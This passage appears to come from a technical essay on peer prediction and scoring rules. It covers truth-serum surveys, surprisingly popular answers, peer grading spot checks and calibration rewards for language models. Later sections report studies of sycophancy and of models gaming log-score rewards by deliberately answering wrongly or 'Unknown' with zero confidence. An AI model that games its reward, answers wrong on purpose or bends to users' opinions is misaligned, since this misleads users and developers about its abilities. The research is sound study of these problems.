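If Clara had stopped early and knew that Tom had not, she would give Ruth a 44% chance of saying "yes". That is closer to 2/3 than to 0, and the closer number has the higher expected score under the Brier rule. If Clara had never stopped early, with the same knowledge of Tom, she would give Ruth 28%, which is closer to 0. Tom's prediction is always midway between the two numbers that could be scored, and Clara's history moves her belief to the side that matches her honest answer. The same is true if Tom had stopped early, so Clara doesn't need to know what he said.

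Honesty is a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more, and the organizer still doesn't need to know the prior. Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended the guarantee to questions with more than two answers in 2013. However, the robust version lacks the original's protection against unanimous answers. If all three people say "no" and predict that nobody will say "yes", each gets a perfect score. Mytsyk and colleagues also describe a randomized form, which fixes the group's total payment so that no other equilibrium can pay the group more than honesty does.

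### Psychologists on their own research practices

Prelec and two colleagues used the original serum in a survey of American psychologists, published in 2012. It covered ten questionable research practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to making up data. The researchers emailed 5,964 academics at major universities, and 2,155 responded, though a third of them didn't finish. For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever engaged in it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it.

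The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individuals for their scores. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity that the respondent picked from a list of five. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, according to a scoring method published in *Science*. They linked to the article without explaining the formula, and they did use it to set the donations. They told the control group only that they would donate on each respondent's behalf.

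The first two columns of figures show the percentage who admitted each practice. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how many psychologists had actually engaged in it.

| Practice | Control | Truth serum | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4 | 66.5 | 78 |
| Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9 | 58.0 | 72 |
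| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8 | 50.0 | 67 |
| Excluding data after seeing how this changes the results | 38.2 | 43.4 | 62 |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 | 42 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 | 54 |
| Rounding down a p value | 22.0 | 23.3 | 39 |
| Stopping data collection early | 15.6 | 22.5 | 36 |
| Claiming without knowing that demographics don't affect the results | 3.0 | 4.5 | 13 |
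| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 | 9 |

The average admission rate for practices other than falsification rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only two increases, for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, were statistically significant after the correction for ten comparisons. Admissions of falsification almost tripled, but at most a few dozen people made them, and the increase could be due to chance. The incentive seemed to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people lie more about those, but this pattern was no longer significant when the falsification question was excluded.

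The survey is weak evidence for Prelec's formula in particular. The treated group was both asked to tell the truth and told that truth would be rewarded, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two effects. Hardly any respondent could have checked the claim, since that would have meant working through the article and estimating everyone else's predictions. A different formula described in the same words might have produced the same admissions. In the Pittsburgh experiments on the binarized rule, people who were told only that honesty paid were more accurate than people who saw the payoffs. The survey tested a similar assurance, backed by a gift to charity.

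The researchers also did not know the true answers, so they had to assume that a higher admission rate was a more honest one. That assumption is reasonable for falsifying data, which few people would confess to without having done it. It is less certain for vague items such as failing to report every measure. A respondent who has just read that truthfulness earns money for charity may search her memory harder or interpret the question more broadly.

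The estimates in the last column of the table depend on further assumptions. Each is the geometric mean of three figures from the truth-serum group: the admission rate, the average guess at how many psychologists engage in the practice, and the admission rate divided by the average guess at how many offenders would admit it. If 20% admit something and respondents think that half of those who did it would admit it, the third figure is 40%. For falsification, the admission rate is 1.7% and the estimate is 9%, so the other two figures must average around 20%. This estimate therefore mostly reflects what psychologists suspect about one another.

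*Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (Fiedler and Schwarz, 2015) argues that the survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec overestimates prevalence, because asking whether people have ever done something doesn't measure how often they do it. Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed German psychologists and multiplied the share who had ever engaged in a practice by how often those people repeated it. The results were lower by orders of magnitude. For example, if 40% of researchers do something in one study out of twenty, it affects 2% of studies. This doesn't contradict the American admission rates in the table, which measure a different quantity, but it is a reason not to read them as the share of research that is tainted. The American researchers' own follow-up supports the same point. They asked 133 people at a conference about various practices, and let some of them say how often they had engaged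 in each one instead of just answering yes or no. In that group, 64% of the admissions were "once or twice".

### Picking the answer that beats its prediction

In the survey, the truth about each respondent was private, and the score was meant to give her a reason to report it. Comparing actual and predicted answers can also help a principal find the truth when a question has one correct answer for everybody. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

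Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the true answer is no, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both percentages but not which situation they are in, so their average prediction of the yes vote must fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and the method selects "no".

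If people initially consider the two situations equally likely, those who vote yes predict that 78% of people will vote yes, and those who vote no predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, which leaves 27% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 40% of the votes, the rule chooses "no". If Philadelphia had been the capital, "yes" would have received 90% of the votes against a predicted 77%, and the rule would have chosen "yes".

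Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this by constructing two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but different correct answers. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
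| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In this model, 95% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and only 17% would vote yes if Columbia were not. The respondents' predictions provide information about these imaginary situations that their votes and confidence cannot.

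The rule gives respondents no reason to be honest. A respondent who wants "no" to win can predict a very low share for "no", so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by the Bayesian truth serum when a topic is controversial enough that they might do this.

### How often the rule was right

The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups answered questions about the 50 state capitals, another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions, and dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople each estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it was wrong 35.8% less often than the majority answer and 24.2% less often than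 the winner of a confidence-weighted vote. It was wrong 22.2% less often than the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

With the artworks, the rule corrected a bias toward low prices. Most works sell for less than $30,000, so a person who doesn't recognize a painting sensibly guesses a low price. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Respondents expected few votes for a high price, so the rule in effect needed only about 25% of the votes to choose one.

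Errors fell by 48% on the state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge respondents, who came from Mechanical Turk, predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items. When predictions are close to an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is nearly always the majority's answer, so the rule had few chances to change the result. Prelec and colleagues see this as a safe failure, because respondents who can't predict the vote only move the result towards an ordinary majority.

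That is true as long as the predictions are uninformative. The theorem assumes that the correct answer is more popular than it would be if it were false, and that people's predictions take both possibilities into account. If the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the rule will choose the answer that fits it.

### Crowds of language models

In the Philadelphia question, a minority know the answer and expect to be outvoted. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether groups of language models contain such a minority. They asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions, sampling each model 25 times per question at each of two randomness settings. They also asked the models to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, events after the models' training,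 and 35 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

The surprisingly popular rule did not consistently improve accuracy. On the reading questions, its accuracy for each model was within about two percentage points of the same model's majority vote. On the questions about later events, every method performed at chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was correct 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that an answer's surprising popularity can be evidence against it.

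The last result has a simpler explanation. On those 35 questions, the individual models' majority votes were right only 9% to 29% of the time, so reversing them would have been right at least 71% of the time. Any other rule that followed the models' votes would also have looked good in reverse. The more general finding, that the rule doesn't help, rests on four sets of questions. A plausible cause is that repeated samples from one model draw on the same knowledge, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. When models were shown random strings of characters and had to choose among four letters, some pairs agreed more often than chance would explain, with a correlation as high as 0.35. The models were also much better at predicting how the others would vote than at judging which answer was right.

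Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the surprisingly popular rule can be less accurate than majority voting even when the models make independent errors. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. Majority voting breaks the tie at random, so it is right 7/8 of the time. The surprisingly popular rule always gets these ties wrong. Because the two good models always agree, the principal expects each one's vote to match the other's, which raises the expected count for the correct answer to 2.33 votes. It gets only 2, so the rule picks the wrong answer.

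Ai and colleagues therefore reverse part of the calculation. They work out how many votes to expect for each answer if each model had answered differently. In the tied case, this lowers the expected count for the correct answer to 1.67, so the correct answer wins. They prove that if this independence assumption holds and no model is worse than guessing, the correct answer's average lead is largest under the reversed rule, smaller under a majority vote and smallest under the original rule. In simulations of four models choosing between two options, with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time, the majority vote 85.1% and the reversed rule 90.5%.

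With real models, the reversed rule raised accuracy only slightly, from 89.3% to 90.0% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which the best single model scored 91.0%. But Ai and colleagues estimated the expected votes from how often the models agreed over the whole set of questions, after shuffling the order of the options, instead of asking the models to predict the votes on each question. Those averages don't show that Philadelphia is an especially tempting wrong answer, which is the information Prelec and colleagues wanted from their respondents. So the theorem shows that agreement rates are a poor substitute for predictions about a particular question, but not how well models would do with such predictions if some of them knew better than the rest. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a more favorable result from 2023, in which Naman Goel found that language models' surprisingly likely responses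 were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

### The serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum itself to train language models, aiming to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up its own answer in favor of the user's opinion. They gave a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sampled 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". They scored the responses against one another with Prelec's formula, without using the correct answers, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

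When the user stated an opinion on 100 test questions, the small open-weight model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer 23% of the time before training and 4% after, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The same training did not significantly reduce sycophancy on this test in three of four other small models, one of which had little to begin with. In the fourth, sycophancy fell significantly under only one of two prompts, and the researchers had picked that version of the model by hand, with the help of the correct answers.

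It isn't clear that the serum's logic explains the success with SmolLM3. When the researchers removed the prediction score, the model began giving the same answer to everything. When they kept only the prediction score, which doesn't reward one answer over another, sycophancy still fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full formula. Their explanations for this are untested. One is that the prompt made the difference, because it told the model it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected.

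The robust version has the better guarantee for a group of 64, but it didn't reduce sycophancy. After training with it, the model changed its answer 11 percentage points more often, and the randomized form made almost no difference. A simpler mechanism called the peer truth serum, which rewards a response for agreeing with another and gives a larger reward when the shared answer has been rare in the past, reduced sycophancy by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that training works when the reward is higher for rarer answers, whether or not honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. But the robust version's rewards are much noisier, because it scores each response against only two others while the original formula uses all 64, and that noise alone could explain the failure. The researchers also ran each version only once.

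Even if the serum works as intended, it can only bring out what the model already believes, and a model with a false belief would learn to keep it when a user objects. Training directly on correct answers reduced SmolLM3's sycophancy to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation, so the serum is mainly of interest for questions without labeled answers.

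## Spot checks in peer grading

A principal can often check some answers but not all of them. In a large class where students grade one another's essays, the teacher has time to regrade only a few. Careful reading takes effort, and a student who gains nothing from it may skim and guess. The teacher can discourage this by regrading some essays at random and taking points from students who graded them inaccurately.

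### How many papers to check

A lazy student saves the effort of reading, which we can measure in points as c. The teacher regrades a share p of the papers, a regrade exposes a lazy grade with probability d, and the penalty is L. The lazy student then loses p × d × L on average, so careful reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L ≥ c

Suppose essays either pass or fail and half deserve to pass, so a guess is wrong half the time. If the effort of reading an essay is as unwelcome to a student as losing 1 point, and the penalty for a wrong grade is 10 points, then p, the chance that the teacher regrades an essay, must be at least 1/(0.5 × 10), or one in five. Each regrade checks every student who graded that essay. In a class of 100 where each student writes one essay and grades four, regrading 20 essays is enough to motivate 400 careful grades.

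This assumes that careful students never fail a check. If they reach the right verdict only 80% of the time, careful grading lowers the chance of failing from 50% to 20%, so d is 0.3 and the teacher has to regrade a third of the papers. The condition doesn't depend on what other students do, so careful grading is a dominant strategy.

Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks needed. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) compare this to ticket inspections on public transport, where rare inspections require heavy fines. A teacher can't raise the penalty indefinitely, because grading usually counts for only a small part of the course mark.

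### Why rewarding agreement can require more checks

The teacher could also use a peer-prediction score for the papers she doesn't regrade. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this can require more checks than a simpler scheme that gives graders a fixed reward for every unchecked paper, even though the peer-prediction score uses extra information.

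The trouble is that students can coordinate on features they see at a glance, such as length, formatting or spelling mistakes. In the earlier example of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, grading by length earned 0.5 and careful reading 0.18. Suppose the teacher multiplies these scores by 10, and length has nothing to do with quality. The average points per paper are then:

| | Everyone grades by length | Everyone reads carefully |
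|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0 | −1 |
| Checked paper | −5 | −2 |
| Unchecked paper, fixed payment | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked paper, peer score | +5 | +1.8 |

With the fixed payment, careful reading gains 3 points on a checked paper and takes 1 point of effort, so the teacher needs to check a third of the papers. With the peer score, careful students also give up 3.2 points on every unchecked paper. They are better off only if 3p is at least 1 + 3.2(1 − p), which means checking 68% of the papers. Making grading by length unstable requires checking 75%, because a student who starts reading while everyone else goes by length agrees with them only by chance and loses all 5 points on each unchecked paper. Giving agreement less weight lowers the share that must be checked towards a third, but never below it.

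The general proof follows the same steps. For honest grading to be the best equilibrium for everyone, the teacher has to make the low-effort equilibrium either pay less than honesty or impossible to sustain. In both cases, the checks have to compensate students for the effort of reading and for the peer reward they lose by grading honestly, whereas under the fixed payment they only have to compensate for the effort. The hybrid therefore never needs fewer checks than the fixed payment, provided that the low-effort equilibrium would exist and pay at least as much as honesty if reading took no effort and the teacher checked nothing. Gao and colleagues showed that designs from a dozen papers, including correlated agreement and the robust truth serum, meet this condition when all students see the same low-effort signal and each of its values is equally likely.

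They also proved that without ground truth, no design that works without knowing the distribution of the signals can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium. Payments under such a design depend only on the reports, which could describe either quality or length. If the design pays more for reports with the statistical pattern that quality has in one class, length could have that same pattern in another class.

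### Which equilibrium students would choose

The theorem sets a demanding test, counting a scheme as successful only if no other equilibrium gives any student a higher payoff than honest grading. In the example, careful reading is an equilibrium under the peer score even with no checks. If everyone else reads carefully, a student who switches to grading by length loses 1.8 points and saves only 1 point of effort. With the fixed payment and no checks, nobody has a reason to read. Compared with that scheme, the peer score could therefore spare the teacher all her regrading if students expect one another to read carefully, but would double it if they expect one another to grade by length and she has to change their minds.

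The players in the Halloween candy experiment found uninformative equilibria without talking to each other, so the second possibility is realistic. Still, "always say gummy bears" is an easier convention to find than one based on the features of an essay. In a later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede that a large class might not settle on a single feature, but suggest that students who combine several features could still reach similar estimates. The degree of similarity matters, because if skimming students agreed on fewer than 58% of papers in the example, careful reading would earn everyone a higher reward even without checks.

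*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also hold the payments fixed, although a principal who checks less often could offer larger payments. It proposes measuring a peer score by the share of tasks a principal would have to check to get an equally useful score. In the paper's simulations, 50 workers answered questions with four options, five workers to a question, and earned more for each worker they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, simply rewarding agreement was better than checking 60% of the tasks, and correlated agreement was slightly worse than checking 50%. When everyone made little effort, the peer scores did poorly because each worker's answers were compared with noise.

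These simulations don't answer the objection about low-effort signals, because the simulated workers reported honestly and those who made no effort answered at random, so they had nothing to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals exist in many real settings and could be a strong argument against peer prediction. They point to a design by Kong and Schoenebeck for cases where careful graders can also see what skimming graders see. It gives careful graders credit for correctly predicting the low-effort signals, to reward their extra effort.

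### Passing a few checked answers along

The teacher can also use her regrades to measure a few students' accuracy, then use those students to measure others. Suppose she finds that Maya is right 80% of the time. Leo grades many of the same papers as Maya, including ones the teacher hasn't seen. If Leo is right with probability b and their errors are independent, they should agree on a fraction 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) of those papers. If they agree on 68%, b must be 0.8. Leo's other grades can then help measure a third student.

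Goel and Faltings built a payment rule on this idea. For pass-or-fail grades, a student earns her accuracy on good papers plus her accuracy on bad papers, minus 1. Leo earns 0.6, but he would earn −0.6 if he reversed every grade. A student who guesses earns 0. Ordinary peer prediction can't penalize a whole class for reversing its grades, but this rule can because the chain starts from the teacher's answers. Leo's expected pay doesn't depend on how accurate Maya is. If she were right only 60% of the time, they would agree on 56% of papers, and the calculation would still put Leo's accuracy at 0.8.

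A weak partner makes the estimate much noisier. Even if the teacher knows Maya's accuracy exactly, the standard error of Leo's estimated accuracy with 30 shared papers is about 14 percentage points if Maya is right 80% of the time and 45 points if she is right 60% of the time. In simulations with yes-or-no questions, 30 checked tasks given to five workers were enough to start a chain of several hundred. Goel and Faltings also ran a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, in which workers paid this way spent longer on difficult language questions and answered more accurately.

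The chain can fail when students grade by a feature that is easy to observe, such as length, because their errors are then dependent. Suppose Maya reads two thirds of her papers, grades the rest by length, and is right 70% of the time overall. Leo grades every paper by length. They agree on all the papers Maya graded by length and half of those she read, or 67% in total. The formula then estimates Leo's accuracy at 92%, when it is really 50%. If the teacher's checks lead Maya to read every paper, Leo gains nothing from his shortcut, so the method relies on the first students in the chain doing their work properly.

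### Whether the scores measure good grading

Students also want their own marks to be fair, which a good average incentive doesn't guarantee. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They say a scheme has measurement integrity if its rewards reliably reflect the quality of each person's reports.

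They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four papers per assignment from 0 to 10. They then repeated the tests on about 10,900 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. To test measurement separately from incentives, they first assumed that everyone reported honestly. The simplest method, which scores students by how close they come to the average grade for each paper, was among the best. In the simulations, its scores were almost perfectly correlated with accuracy after enough assignments. Most peer-prediction mechanisms did worse. Without major changes, Kong's determinant mechanism would have given every student a score of zero, because it needs far more than four papers when there are eleven possible grades.

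The real course data may favor the simple method because the "true" grades came partly from the instructors and partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades. A student who graded close to the average could therefore look more accurate than she was.

The simple method is also easy to game. In the simulations, a student could usually improve her rank by moving her grades halfway towards the expected class average. If most of the class gave every paper 10, she did better by doing the same. Two mechanisms based on mutual information came closest to combining accurate measurement with resistance to gaming, once Burrell and Schoenebeck added a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. With one of them, none of the tested strategies improved a student's rank on average. But the simulations did not include shared signals that students could observe with little effort, which Burrell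 and Schoenebeck left for later work.

Turning scores into rewards can lose some of this accuracy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows that a principal can keep agents with many different attitudes to reward honest by converting each score into a lottery for a single prize, much like the binarized rule. But the resulting rewards often respond less to the quality of the work than the scores do. The paper proposes a mechanism, enforced agreement, that avoids much of this loss for yes-or-no signals.

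Evidence from real classrooms is limited. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL in Switzerland. Students earned extra credit for grading quizzes, and those rewarded by a version of the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those under other reward schemes. It isn't clear whether they worked harder or just reported more honestly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown say that their system of spot checks and fixed payments worked well over three years of a large class. Both kinds of scheme can evidently work in a course, but these results don't show which would need fewer regrades in the same class.

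### Annotators who compare answers from language models

Companies pay annotators to compare pairs of answers from a language model, then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on such comparisons for its Llama 2 model. They point out that annotators can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true. Annotators who all judge by tone will agree with one another, and their labels may teach the model to make confident false statements.

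A company can spot-check annotators by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. But careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better, which makes some questions useless as tests. Suppose again that careful reading costs 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer to a test question is 10. If 95% of careful annotators prefer the same answer, reading lowers the failure rate from 50% to 5%, and about 22% of the questions have to be tests to make reading worthwhile. If only 60% prefer the same answer, reading lowers the failure rate only to 40%, and every question would have to be a test.

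Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also recommend test questions with clear answers, and add that these should look like the other questions. They suggest choosing questions on which a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the tenth of questions where it was most confident.

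They tried this with 90 annotators on the recruitment platform Prolific and compared the hidden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who passed all the hidden questions were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed any, and this gap was larger than with the obvious checks. The hidden questions were therefore better at identifying careless annotators, but this doesn't show that they made anyone more careful. A reward model may also be most confident when one answer looks better at a glance, and an annotator who only skimmed the answers would pass such a test. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the questions, and those experts could favor pairs in which the answer that sounds more confident is false.

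Longer tests reduce the uncertainty in an annotator's result only slowly. If the company pays a bonus for passing, an annotator who is comfortably above the pass mark can relax until she is just above it, so her result remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. This uncertainty is costly because annotators dislike risk. In Liu and colleagues' model, a single test question would be enough for a risk-neutral annotator. Goel and Faltings add that workers can learn to recognize test questions that a company reuses.

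Some companies collect comparisons from anonymous users, whom they can't easily test or put under contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting such data using differences in performance between models. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) rewards people for agreeing with their peers about which item in each pair is better. It warns that, in general, paying for agreement can lead people to hide what they know when they expect to be in the minority. An annotator who notices a subtle error in a convincing answer is in that position.

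In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) set out three properties that a payment scheme for annotators should have, covering uninformed equilibria, truthfulness and effort. They "hope to prove" that their proposed design, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three. If the design uses neither ground truth nor knowledge of how annotators' impressions are distributed, the impossibility result of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also applies to it, and in some settings annotators will earn more by agreeing on tone than on truth.

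## Language models trained with proper scoring rules

Companies use annotators' comparisons late in a language model's training, but the first stage, pretraining, needs only text and a scoring rule. The model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This logarithm is the log score, and the process is repeated over an enormous amount of text. If "Paris" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, the model scores best on average by giving it a probability of 0.7.

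In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this training should leave a model fairly well calibrated. If the model gave too little probability to the texts it rates as likely, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would improve its log score, so training would not yet have optimized that score. The pretrained version of GPT-4 was indeed well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

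A calibrated model can still state falsehoods, because users see its answer without the probabilities behind it. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability is calibrated, but if it picks one as its answer, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues proved a related bound for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead.

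### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were graded this way. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

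They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Some school examinations have long used such penalties, but most language model tests that used them did not state the penalty in the question.

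Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025. Telling the models about a one-point penalty raised their average scores under that penalty; GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61) but raised every score when the one-point penalty was stated (Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55). A developer who chooses methods by accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that reduces false statements.

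With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They responded to the stated rule, but not nearly enough. Developers probably have to train a model on a scoring rule to make it follow the rule closely.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers train models to reason by having them attempt the same question many times. A program checks each answer against a key, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as the tests do.

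Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

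p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That score is p², which rises with p, so a model also scores higher on average by choosing the answer more likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

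RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model takes many quizzes with different thresholds, and stating a confidence of q means answering the quizzes whose threshold is below q and abstaining on the rest. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if every threshold has some weight, honest confidence is the best report and deliberately giving a worse answer never raises the expected score. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on threshold t, the weighted total of the quiz scores equals RLCR's reward. This is the same construction as Schervish's bundle of decisions, with "answer or abstain" in place of "umbrella or no umbrella".

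### When a deliberate mistake pays

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score, which is also strictly proper, can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. With the log score, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A calibrated answer with p = 0.5 then earns 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states a confidence of zero. The table shows the expected reward for calibrated answers under several designs, all of which give the deliberate mistake a reward of 0.

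| Chance of being correct | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Under the log version, the deliberate mistake earns a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The log score is still strictly proper, but unlike a weather forecaster, the model can affect the outcome it forecasts, because it chooses its own answer.

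Damani and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this. When the stated confidence is low, the confidence penalty is larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one, and this gap must never exceed the reward for being correct. With the Brier penalty, the gap is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. With the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A developer can still use the log score by setting a minimum stated confidence. If that minimum is 1/203, a reward of about 5.3 for a correct answer is enough.

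Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would learn the exploit during training. They showed it up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw, with the option of giving an invalid answer. The model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time. With the log version, it almost always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration perfect. The same happened when they used the Brier penalty alone to train a model to answer ordinary questions. Accuracy stayed at 62% when that penalty adjusted only the analysis and the confidence, not the answer.

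The log version did not collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. But Tan and colleagues found the exploit on ordinary questions with a 3-billion-parameter model. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, training with the log reward gave 20% accuracy on easy questions and 2% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when training for correctness alone. On difficult math problems, both the log reward and the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

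In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training on all four datasets, as did the log reward with a larger bonus for correctness. However, one of the rewards they had proved safe, meaning that it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, still lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points on the difficult math problems, which suggests that a safe reward can still be hard to learn from.

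### What RLCR changed

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often couldn't know the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

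The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The third row adds a second model of the same size, trained only to estimate whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
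|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
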